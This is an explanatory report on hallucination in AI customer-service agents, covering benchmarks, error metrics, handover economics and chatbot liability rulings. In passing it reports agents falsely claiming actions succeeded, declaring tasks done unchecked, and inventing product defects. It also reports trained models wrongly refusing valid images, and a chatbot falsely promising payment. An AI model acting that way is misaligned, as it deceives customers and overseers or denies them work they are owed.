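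The share of LLaVA's image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 53% to 12%. Huang warns that shorter descriptions improve this measure just by mentioning fewer objects, both absent and present. Khayatan and colleagues noticed that their early method of producing examples could bias models towards very short or very long descriptions, so they redesigned it to keep the two replies in each pair similar in length.

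#### Editing the model's internal states

A language model combines information from earlier tokens through components called attention heads. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each head's output into a part from the image tokens and a part from the text tokens. They estimate how the next word's probability would change without each part. If the image part makes the word less likely and the text part makes it more likely, they reduce the text part.

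They report fewer hallucinations on five tests, with limited effect on other abilities and a modest increase in computing time. Their work also shows why measuring a model's attention to the picture is not enough: a head can give most of its attention to the image while the text still determines the word. However, image and text are not fully separate, because in later layers the text tokens already carry information from the image.

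Other methods edit the weights permanently. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, found that earlier edits of this kind made models repeat themselves and lose coherence. They attribute the damage to removing ordinary meaning along with the hallucinations. Their method compares the model's internal states for faithful and hallucinated descriptions of the same image, isolates the part that appears only in the hallucinated ones, and changes only the weights most closely aligned with it. On three older models, it reduced hallucinations by 23.4% and kept 97.4% of general ability. The method preserves ability well but leaves about three-quarters of the hallucinations in place.

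#### Training with missing and mistaken pictures

Ahmed and colleagues applied their full method, which includes examples of blank and wrong pictures, to ten models in 15 training runs. The mirage rate fell in every run, from 45–88% before training to 3–18% after. The judge tended to overcount mirages, so the true rates before and after training are probably lower.

As a side effect, the models again declined too often, and how often varied a great deal between runs of the same model. One run of InternVL3-8B reduced mirages to 13.5% and wrongly declined 6% of the proper pictures. Another reduced mirages to 2.9% but wrongly declined 44% of the proper pictures, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

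The trained models did respond to poor image quality. For a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with blank and wrong pictures, the refusal rate on proper pictures rose from 22% to 75% as the researchers blurred them. A customer with a blurred receipt would therefore be more likely to be asked for a better photo than be given an invented date.

Most of the remaining mirages involve confusion between similar pictures. Across four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average mirage rate fell from 74% to 0.4% for blank pictures and from 24% to 3.5% for pictures from an unrelated field, but only from 38% to 24% for wrong pictures from the same field. A shop would meet this problem when a customer asked about one kettle but attached a photo of another.

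## How often it happens, and what the tests measure

The mirage rates in the last experiments are percentages of unsuitable pictures, which are probably a small part of what a shop receives. If one message in fifty came with a photo of the wrong product, a model that produced a mirage for 24% of those photos would do so in about 0.5% of all messages. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what total it is a percentage of.

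### Rates and their denominators

Suppose that 2% of an agent's claims are unsupported, each reply contains five claims, and each conversation contains four replies. If errors occur independently, the chance that m claims include at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.98^m.

| Denominator | Claims in each | Share with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1 | 2% |
| Replies | 5 | 9.6% |
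| Conversations | 20 | 33% |

The last figure is probably too high for a real agent, because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations. One misread date can cause errors in every later claim that depends on it, while many other conversations contain no errors.

The most widely quoted figures use a narrower denominator, the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. They come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by an independent evaluation firm. The original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The rate is:

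hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The firm's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* puts this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* puts the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

This doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of all questions wrong. For some models, the share of all questions a model gets wrong can be calculated from its hallucination rate, h, and its net score, s, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With h and s written as fractions, the share is h(1 − s)/(1 + h).

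| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 69% | 68% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 50% | 65% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% | 59% | 5% |

The firm publishes the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1 and the hallucination rates of the other two models, and the remaining percentages can be calculated from these figures. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers of the three but also the most wrong ones, because it seldom declines to answer.

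The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 25%. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but the rate doubles to 50%.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview's reported hallucination rate of 88% is a share of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, instead describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That can't be right, because the article also reports 54% accuracy, and the two figures would add up to 142%.

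Companies also publish their own rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra. The post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the available models' performance. The 2% doesn't contradict the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the models and the measurements differ.

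Models have improved on this kind of test. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon now gives about 13 right answers for every wrong one on a harder set of questions.

However, the test covers only what a model remembers, not what it sees. A service agent can look up an order instead of recalling it, and reading a blurred receipt is a different kind of difficulty from recalling an obscure fact. A model that declines to guess at obscure facts may still guess at unclear images. For example, the model that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline unanswerable questions still described pictures it had never received.

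### Objects in pictures: CHAIR and POPE

The early tests of hallucination about pictures asked only whether an object was there. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in 2018. It compares the objects that a description mentions with a list of those in the photo, and gives two rates:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences that mention an absent object / all sentences

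If a two-sentence description of an image mentions a table, a cup, a bowl and a spoon, and only the spoon is not in the image, CHAIRᵢ is 25% and CHAIRₛ is 50%.

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, note that CHAIR covers only errors about objects. The usual version recognises 80 types of object, including cups and toasters but not kettles, cracks or dates. A model can also improve its score by writing less, as Huang warned.

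POPE, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the problem of length by asking yes/no questions such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are random ones, common ones, or ones that often appear alongside the objects in the photo. The main score combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall R (the share of present objects that the model confirms):

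F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that answers "yes" every time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even though its answers don't depend on the pictures. Researchers therefore also report how often a model says yes.

A good POPE score gives limited reassurance, because the test covers only the objects its questions mention, and people don't always ask neutrally. Khayatan and colleagues found that models do worse when a question assumes that an absent object is there.

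### Marking the wrong words

Newer tests cover more kinds of error. Mickus and colleagues collected 20,000 answers to questions about photos, in four languages. For each answer, three people marked the exact words that were wrong and labelled each error as an invention, a wrong description of something present, misread text or a miscount. Five models wrote 18,400 of the answers, and the other 1,600 were written by people, with deliberate mistakes.

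Many of the questions were meant to provoke errors with a false assumption or an odd photo, such as one of a three-legged cat. Even so, most annotations of randomly chosen model answers marked no errors. The annotators agreed least about these random answers and most about the human-written ones, where the mistakes were deliberate. Any measured error rate therefore depends partly on who marks the answers.

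An automated judge did worse. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, give each answer one of the error labels or none. Its choice matched that of at least one of the three annotators for 66% of the human-written answers, but for only 46 to 57% of the model-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. Those rates are low for a test that required agreement with only one annotator, though much stronger judges than Gemma 3 are now available.

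### One complaint, several attempts

An agent that takes actions can fail in more ways than a model that describes a photo, and it may fail at a task it previously completed. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 53 customer-support tasks, 18 of which involve images. The tasks come from real conversations, mostly about furniture and home appliances. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for actions such as looking up products, changing orders and arranging returns. A run passes if the database ends up in the right state, the agent made the necessary searches, and its replies contain certain keywords.

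To measure consistency, they used pass^k, the probability that the agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. If it completed a task in c of n runs, then:

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. With three runs and k = 3, a task counts only if the agent completed it in all three.

GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, scored 44.03% at pass^1, 26.42% at pass^2 and 16.98% at pass^3. The pass^3 score is about twice the 8.5% (0.4403³) it would be if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent.

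The three scores together reveal how many tasks GPT-4o completed every time, sometimes or never.

| Successes in three runs | Tasks | Tasks expected if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 13 | 21.9 |
| 0 | 16 | 9.3 |

More tasks fall at both extremes than the equal-difficulty model predicts, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The failures therefore cluster in particular tasks. The pattern is stronger over eight runs, where GPT-4o completed four tasks (7.55%) every time, compared with the roughly 0.1% that the equal-difficulty model predicts.

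Clustering makes some failures easier for a company to handle. If an agent always fails at a certain kind of complaint, a few trial runs will show it, and the company can give those complaints to its staff. The 28 tasks with mixed results are harder to handle, because the agent may well pass a single trial run. Two customers with the same problem can then get different outcomes.

The customer's manner also affected the success rate. On 20 tasks chosen for their sensitivity to it, GPT-4o succeeded 58.3% of the time with calm, patient customers who wrote clearly, and 40.0% of the time with customers who were angry, impatient and vague. Wang and colleagues observe that anger can lead an agent to make up an answer instead of using its tools, but their figures suggest that anger matters less than the other two traits. On its own, anger lowered the success rate by about 3 points, compared with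 10 for impatience and 13 for vagueness.

GPT-4o is long out of date, and so are these percentages. The clustering may last longer, since some complaints will probably always be harder than others.

### Photos, videos and spreadsheets

*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks that involve images, documents, audio or video, and classes 67 of the tasks as customer service. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41.0% of all 100 tasks, while people completed 94.0%. The table shows six models' scores on the customer-service tasks. The group sizes in the headings and the totals in the last column were calculated from the published percentages.

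| Model | Easy (29 tasks) | Medium (28) | Hard (10) | Completed, of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.5% | 28.6% | 0% | 27 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.6% | 28.6% | 20% | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 55.2% | 25.0% | 10% | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.3% | 25.0% | 10% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8% | 21.4% | 20% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.6% | 25.0% | 0% | 15 |

Kimi-K2.5 ties with the overall winner on customer service. All six models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so current agents would probably do better.

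Each task has its own list of checks, and the agent must pass all of them. An agent that passed each of ten independent checks 90% of the time would complete only 35% of such tasks. Gemini 3 Pro failed a task that involved pricing the furniture in a sketch of a wedding layout because it counted 28 chairs instead of 27.

The category is also broader than its name suggests. It includes tasks that few shops would give a support agent, such as making a welcome slide for a hotel guest or writing an Instagram caption for a courier with a complaint.

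Other tasks are much closer to a real complaint. In one, a customer reports that a courier smashed his food and ate some of it, and sends a video as proof. The agent has to find the courier in a spreadsheet and write a report that relies only on what the video shows. MiniMax-M2.5 looked at one frame about every ten seconds, missed the courier throwing the food, and concluded that there was no evidence of aggression. Nothing in the frames it had seen contradicted this, but the report was wrong, and the customer would probably have lost his compensation.

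Liu, Dong and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. The most common failures involved tools. Agents chose the wrong one, left out a necessary step or supplied invalid values. Agents also misread invoices, invented product defects or amounts from blurry evidence, or declared a job finished without checking the result. The last category covers faults that the agent's decisions didn't cause, such as a service being down.

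The stronger models made fewer basic mistakes with tools, so a larger share of their failures came from misunderstanding pictures and not checking their work. *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 209 tasks built on real photos and screenshots, such as choosing flooring to match a picture. Many failures began when the agent misidentified something in the image and then searched for the wrong thing. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 27.3% of the answers right, and no model exceeded 23.8% on the shopping tasks. These scores are low partly because the researchers picked hard cases and removed any that a model could solve without tools.

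Gemini 3 Pro got 36.8% right on the tasks with several images and 23.7% on those with one. Su and colleagues think extra views resolve ambiguities. The difference is only mild evidence for asking a customer for a second photo, because the two groups contained different tasks.

### Product photos

The largest of these shopping tests is *OxyEcomBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com. It tested 20 models on about 6,300 questions from real shopping platforms, sorted into 29 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 69.1 out of 100, and three other models came within 1.2 points of it.

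The averages combine tasks with very different scores. Models averaged 96.3 on single questions about shopping but 23.3 on questions that came up over a long conversation, where they often invented product features or contradicted themselves. The two tasks are scored differently, so the gap is only approximate. Qwen3-VL-32B was an exception in the long conversations, scoring 68.4 when no other model scored above 32.

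Models scored an average of only 20.8 when checking whether a seller's pictures and text matched the product. They tended to overlook a slight difference in colour or a missing accessory and answer that everything matched. When inspecting products for damage, they often missed small defects and judged the item normal.

An agent could therefore wrongly reject a customer's claim when the crack is thin. The results of Asadi and colleagues suggest that it would favour the claim when the photo is missing. Neither study tested refund claims, so this is only a guess.

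The models' average score fell from 86.6 on the easiest level of tasks to 11.6 on the hardest, but the hardest level contains only three tasks. In two of them, the model has to predict what a shopper will buy, and a wrong prediction is not a hallucination about a photo or a record.

Average scores also don't show how bad individual answers are. In *EcomEval*, Xie, Liew and colleagues (2025) had a model grade answers to shopping questions from 0 to 3, had experts review the grades, and converted the results to percentages. An average of 67% on that scale could mean that every answer had a small flaw or that a third were worthless. Only 8 of *EcomEval*'s 37 tasks involve images.

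### Failed tasks and false statements

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, which seems to make an agent's failure rate an upper limit on its hallucination rate. For example, clicking a button that doesn't exist is a hallucination, while opening the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the software is a mistake but not a hallucination.

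The failure rate on a test like *ECom-Bench* can be higher or lower than the share of conversations that contain a hallucination. If the agent in the kettle case invents a crack across the base but issues the refund correctly, the run would still pass, because the database is right and the keywords are there. An agent that asks for a sharper photo and gets no further fails the task without saying anything false.

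One remedy is to score both together. Artificial Analysis does this in a test of legal work, where a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A similar rule would suit customer service. For service-like work, the closest figure comes from Sadon and colleagues, who found false claims about an action or a record in 12.6% of runs. This rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the blocked changes gave the agents unusually many chances to falsely report success.

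*MIRAGE-Bench* also focuses on risky moments. It is unrelated to the similarly named Stanford study of missing images, and it uses only text. Zhang and colleagues ran agents in simulated workplaces, froze them just before a likely error and asked different models for the next step. In one example, a colleague asks the agent a question that its information doesn't answer, and the agent replies "1-2 weeks".

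The eleven models that completed the test hallucinated at 29 to 44% of these points. The rate was 41 to 65% when the task was impossible, but at most 15% when the only hazard was a pop-up advertisement. An agent in ordinary use reaches such points less often, so its rate per step should be much lower.

The judge in that test was another language model. Zhang and colleagues compared three candidates with human labels on 160 cases, and each agreed with the people about 76% of the time. Errors of that size matter most when hallucinations are rare. If r is the true rate, d the share of hallucinations that the judge detects and f the share of sound replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is:

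m = rd + (1 − r)f

If 5% of replies contain hallucinations, a judge that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other replies will flag 13.5% of all replies, and most of those flags will be false. A company can estimate the judge's detection rate (d) and false-alarm rate (f) by having staff label a sample of replies. It can then recover the true rate from the measured rate (m) as (m − f)/(d − f), which gives 5% in this example.

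Simulated customers also make test results less accurate, but it is hard to say whether they make agents look better or worse. In *TOBench*, the customer states the whole problem at once and never invents details. Real customers forget order numbers and send the wrong photo, which makes the agent's job harder. But they also notice when an agent describes a crack that isn't there, and some will correct the agent.

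The samples are small as well. GPT-4o's pass^3 of 17% comes from nine tasks out of 53, and a different set of similar tasks could plausibly have given anywhere from 9 to 29%. On the hard service tasks in *TOBench*, the difference between 10% and 20% is a single task. Even a shop that found no hallucinations in 53 randomly chosen conversations could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 5.5%. It would need about 300 conversations without a hallucination to lower that limit to 1%.

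## What a false answer costs, and who pays

Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each error can do. An irrelevant remark about a kettle's colour wastes a few seconds, but a false assurance that a damaged kettle is safe could lead to an injury.

A false answer can cost the company money through refunds it did not owe, staff time when customers write again, and legal claims. The company may also lose customers who no longer trust it, though it won't always know why they left. Customers may wait for a refund that never comes or be harmed by following bad advice.

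### Wrong refunds and wrong refusals

The shop loses money when an agent refunds a claim that the shop's rules don't cover, and the customer has no reason to complain. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the shop keeps money it owes the customer. The table shows the cost of a wrong refusal for the $45 kettle, using invented figures and assuming the customer writes twice more and then gives up.

| Cost of wrongly refusing the claim | Amount | Who bears it |
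|---|---|---|
| The refund that never comes | $45 | Customer |
| The customer's time on two more messages | $15 | Customer |
| Staff time on those messages | $12 | Shop |
| A one-in-five chance of losing $240 in future profit | $48 | Shop |

The mistake costs $120 in total, and the customer pays half. A shop that looked only at its own accounts would subtract the $45 it had kept from its $60 share and conclude that the mistake cost it $15.

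Wrong refusals are also harder to find. The shop can audit a sample of its recorded refunds, but it mostly learns of a wrong refusal when the customer persists, so an error rate estimated from complaints leaves out customers who gave up.

A false report of a completed refund usually costs less, because the customer eventually gets the money and the main cost is the extra contact.

### When to answer and when to hand over

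Let p be the probability that the agent's answer is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and H the cost of a handover, which means passing the case to a member of staff. If a right answer costs nothing, answering costs (1 − p)W on average. It is cheaper than a handover when:

(1 − p)W < H, or p > 1 − H/W

When a wrong answer costs $120 and a handover costs $6, the agent should answer only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. At 97%, answering costs $3.60 on average, and at 93% it costs $8.40.

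This rule is equivalent to the exam-scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, except that the model hands the question over instead of leaving it blank. A 95% bar corresponds to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and deducts 19 for a wrong one.

Staff make mistakes too. If they err with probability e, and their errors cost as much as the agent's, a handover really costs H + eW. The condition becomes:

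p > 1 − H/W − e

The costs in this table are again invented.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Bar if staff never err | Bar if staff err 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this kettle come in black? | $10 | 40% | 38% |
| Can I have a refund? | $120 | 95% | 93% |
| Is it safe to use with this crack? | $60,000 | 99.99% | 97.99% |

For the safety question, the cost of handing the case to staff hardly matters, and the accuracy required of the agent is almost the same as the staff's own. Demanding 99.99% from the agent makes little sense if staff are right 98% of the time. But the staff's accuracy should be measured on the cases they receive, which are probably harder than average because they include the blurred receipts and hairline cracks. The agent can also tell the customer to unplug the kettle until someone has looked at the case, which causes little inconvenience whether or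 not the kettle turns out to be safe.

A refund decision needs two bars, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let q be the probability that the claim is valid, G the cost of a wrong refund and R the cost of a wrong refusal. Granting the claim costs (1 − q)G on average, and refusing it costs qR. The agent should therefore:

- grant the claim if q > 1 − H/G
- refuse it if q < H/R
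- hand it over otherwise

Whose losses the shop counts can matter more than how accurate the model is. If a wrong grant costs $45 (G) and a wrong refusal costs $120 (R), the agent grants claims that are more than 87% likely to be valid, refuses those below 5%, and hands over the rest. If the shop counts only its own $15 loss from a wrong refusal, the refusal threshold rises from 5% to 40%, and the agent refuses some claims that have almost a 40% chance of being valid.

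These bars apply to individual cases, not to the agent's average. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time on four-fifths of refund questions and 69% of the time on the rest. Its average is 93%, so answering everything costs $8.40 per question, more than the $6 it costs to hand each one over. Answering the easy questions and handing over the others costs an average of $2.16 per question, but this requires an agent that can tell the two groups apart.

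### Evidence on business losses

The figures above are invented because a shop's real costs depend on its products and customers. *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, an overview by the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists many kinds of loss but gives figures for few of them. The largest figure is the roughly $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made a false claim about a space telescope in a promotional demonstration. That loss reflected investors' reaction to a product launch, so it doesn't help estimate the cost of a wrong answer about a refund.

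According to the overview, customers forgive mistakes by people more readily than mistakes by AI. If so, a staff error costs less than the same error by the agent. If it costs half as much, the refund bar in the last column of the table rises from 93% to 94%. The overview also describes a hidden "tax" that companies pay on AI because people must find and fix its errors. If a person reviews every reply at $6 each, the agent saves nothing over a handover.

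Foley & Lardner's overview also warns that a support agent could tell customers to attempt an unsafe repair. A city chatbot in New York has already given advice that would have led people to break the law.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known legal case about a company's own chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

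Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline into February. A representative then admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it caused a loss.

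Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and news reports often attribute that wording to the airline itself. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

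The airline also pointed to the terms of its tariff, but this defense failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a well-drafted contract term could protect a company.

The ruling also gives little idea of how much care is enough. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but the airline had not said what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release at the end of that month, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

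The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. By the tribunal's own method, Moffatt was owed C$20 more. It added the two ticket prices, C$794.98 and C$845.38, and got C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, then made another C$10 error in calculating one of the reduced fares.

If every wrong answer cost C$812 and a handover cost C$6, the agent would need more than 99.3% confidence to justify answering. But few customers would write emails for months and then file a claim. If one in 50 did, liability would add only about C$16 to the average cost of a wrong answer. Such small claims give a company little financial reason to fix its chatbot.

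### The doctors who were not specialists

A consumer association can sue before a customer loses money. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, an association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, brought such a case against Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company. In April 2025, the chatbot on Aesthetify's website described the company's two managing directors, "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither completed any specialist training. In two further answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

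Nobody disputed that the company's website had never made these claims. It did advertise some of the company's other doctors as specialists, and the chatbot may have mixed up the doctors. The answers were hallucinations by the test of support.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected Aesthetify's argument that its chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously, on statistical probabilities. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that the company controlled well enough, and its main evidence was how easily the company had fixed it. After a warning letter, Aesthetify had added an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter to suppress the German word for a medical specialist. The court also compared the chatbot to a program that drafts contracts without human involvement, whose output an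 earlier ruling had attributed to the company behind it.

Aesthetify also said that an outside firm had developed and trained the chatbot. The court rejected this defence because it treated the firm as acting on Aesthetify's behalf. A shop that buys its agent from a vendor should therefore expect to be liable to customers itself, whether or not it can recover the money from the vendor.

The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. Each culpable breach of the order could bring a fine of up to €250,000. In June, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, listed the ruling as not final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed.

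DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German cases may point to a trend of courts effectively holding companies strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for what their chatbots tell customers. This describes the results better than the reasoning, at least in Canada, where the tribunal required negligence but found it on very little evidence.

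The same article found no similar decision in the United States as of 15 June 2026. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

South Africa had no reported case either when Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) reviewed its law in October in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*. They expect the company that deploys the chatbot to be liable, because South African law already recognises negligent misrepresentation and the Consumer Protection Act prohibits misleading representations to consumers.

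### Search engines and general chatbots

Several other recent rulings concern AI systems that were not serving a company's own customers. LG München I (2026), a ruling by a Munich regional court, concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Two related publishers complained that searching for one of them together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview associating them with subscription traps and other dubious practices. The overview connected the publishers with other companies, though none of the linked pages did.

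On 28 May 2026, the court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements. It held that the overview was Google's own content because its wording and claims went beyond the search results. The court noted that Google could have checked the text by comparing it with the pages it drew on. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal.

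A Berlin court reached a different result on 1 June in a trademark case (SKW Schwarz, *KI Flash*, 2026). A perfume company objected to Google's overviews because they pointed users to cheaper imitations. The court found that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, partly because the text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one. A shop's service agent seems closer to the Munich case, because it answers on the shop's behalf about the shop's own products and rules.

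In the main Chinese case, a general chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus, according to City News Service. When the user challenged the answer, the chatbot falsely promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (October 2026) gives three reasons. The chatbot is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the provider. It is a service rather than a product, so the provider is liable only if at fault. The provider was not at fault, given its warnings and its safeguards against hallucination, and the user had shown no actual harm. In their legal commentaries, Song and Wang date the ruling to December 2025, while Liang dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

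The first reason probably protects a shop less than it protected the developer. Nobody had asked that chatbot to offer compensation, but a shop that connects its agent to the payment system has authorised it to grant refunds.

The American case in Cai's comparison is *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely said that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. As in Munich, the claimant was the subject of the false statement, not a customer who had relied on it.

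### "The customer could have checked"

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Although the chatbot's reply linked to that rule, the tribunal said that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another, and that Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate.

Google argued similarly in Munich that users could follow the links and compare. The court accepted that they could, but held that being able to disprove a false statement through further research does not remove liability for it. It drew on earlier rulings about newspaper readers who see only the front page. Aesthetify argued that visitors would also look at the doctors' profiles, which were correct, but it lost on every claim.

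The defence therefore looks weak when the company published both the false statement and the correct one. It might be stronger when the customer holds the evidence. None of these cases depended on a photo a customer had sent, so they do not settle what happens when an agent misreads one.

If the agent refuses a refund by telling the owner of the cracked kettle that the receipt is dated 3 November, the customer can look at the receipt and see 8 November, but the refusal still stands. A claim like Moffatt's would fit badly, because the customer is not deceived and does not rely on the statement. The customer would probably sue instead for the refund, which is still due under the shop's own rules.

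A customer who is told that the heating element looks undamaged may not be able to check, and may well use the kettle because of that statement. Reliance and harm would then be easier to show, and the damages could be far larger than the price of a kettle.

### "The system carried a warning"

Warnings have helped the providers of general chatbots in court. The Hangzhou court found no fault partly because of the provider's warnings and technical safeguards. In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong counted in its favour. Liang expects Chinese courts to increasingly judge providers against China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, and advises companies to keep dated copies of their warnings and logs of incidents.

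Google had less success with the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. The Munich court noted that the overview contained no indication that it might be unreliable, so the ruling leaves open whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome. But the court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and check every link.

That objection is stronger against a shop. A shop knows its own refund period and can check a reply against it, whereas a general chatbot's developer cannot know the location of every university campus. Customers also ask the agent so that they don't have to read the rules themselves, and they can't tell from a notice that "AI can make mistakes" which sentence is wrong.

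The warning defence has rarely been tested in cases involving a company's own service agent. The Moffatt decision mentions no warning, and Aesthetify argued only that the public already knows that AI makes mistakes. A specific warning would probably be a stronger defence, such as a note that the agent could not read the date on the receipt and that staff will confirm it before the shop decides.

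## When an agent should decline to answer

An agent can warn a customer that it couldn't read a date only if the system detects the problem. Abstention, which means declining to make a claim or give an answer because the evidence is too weak, also depends on detection. The agent might leave the claim out, ask for a sharper photo or hand the case to staff. In each case it needs a score that separates the claims it probably has right from those it probably has wrong.

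### Confidence, coverage and risk

Confidence is a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. It is well calibrated if it matches the actual rate, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch, the expected calibration error, sorts n answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / n) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

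Suppose an agent gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and 0, so the average error is 10 points.

To decide when to abstain, an agent needs confidence scores that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. The agent in the earlier example, which was right 99% of the time on most refund questions and 69% on the rest, could attach its 93% average to every answer and be perfectly calibrated overall, but the shop still couldn't tell which questions to hand over. AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

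The shop then sets a threshold and lets the agent answer only above it. Coverage is the share of questions the agent answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 refund questions. Each row adds the questions that fall between its threshold and the threshold in the row above.

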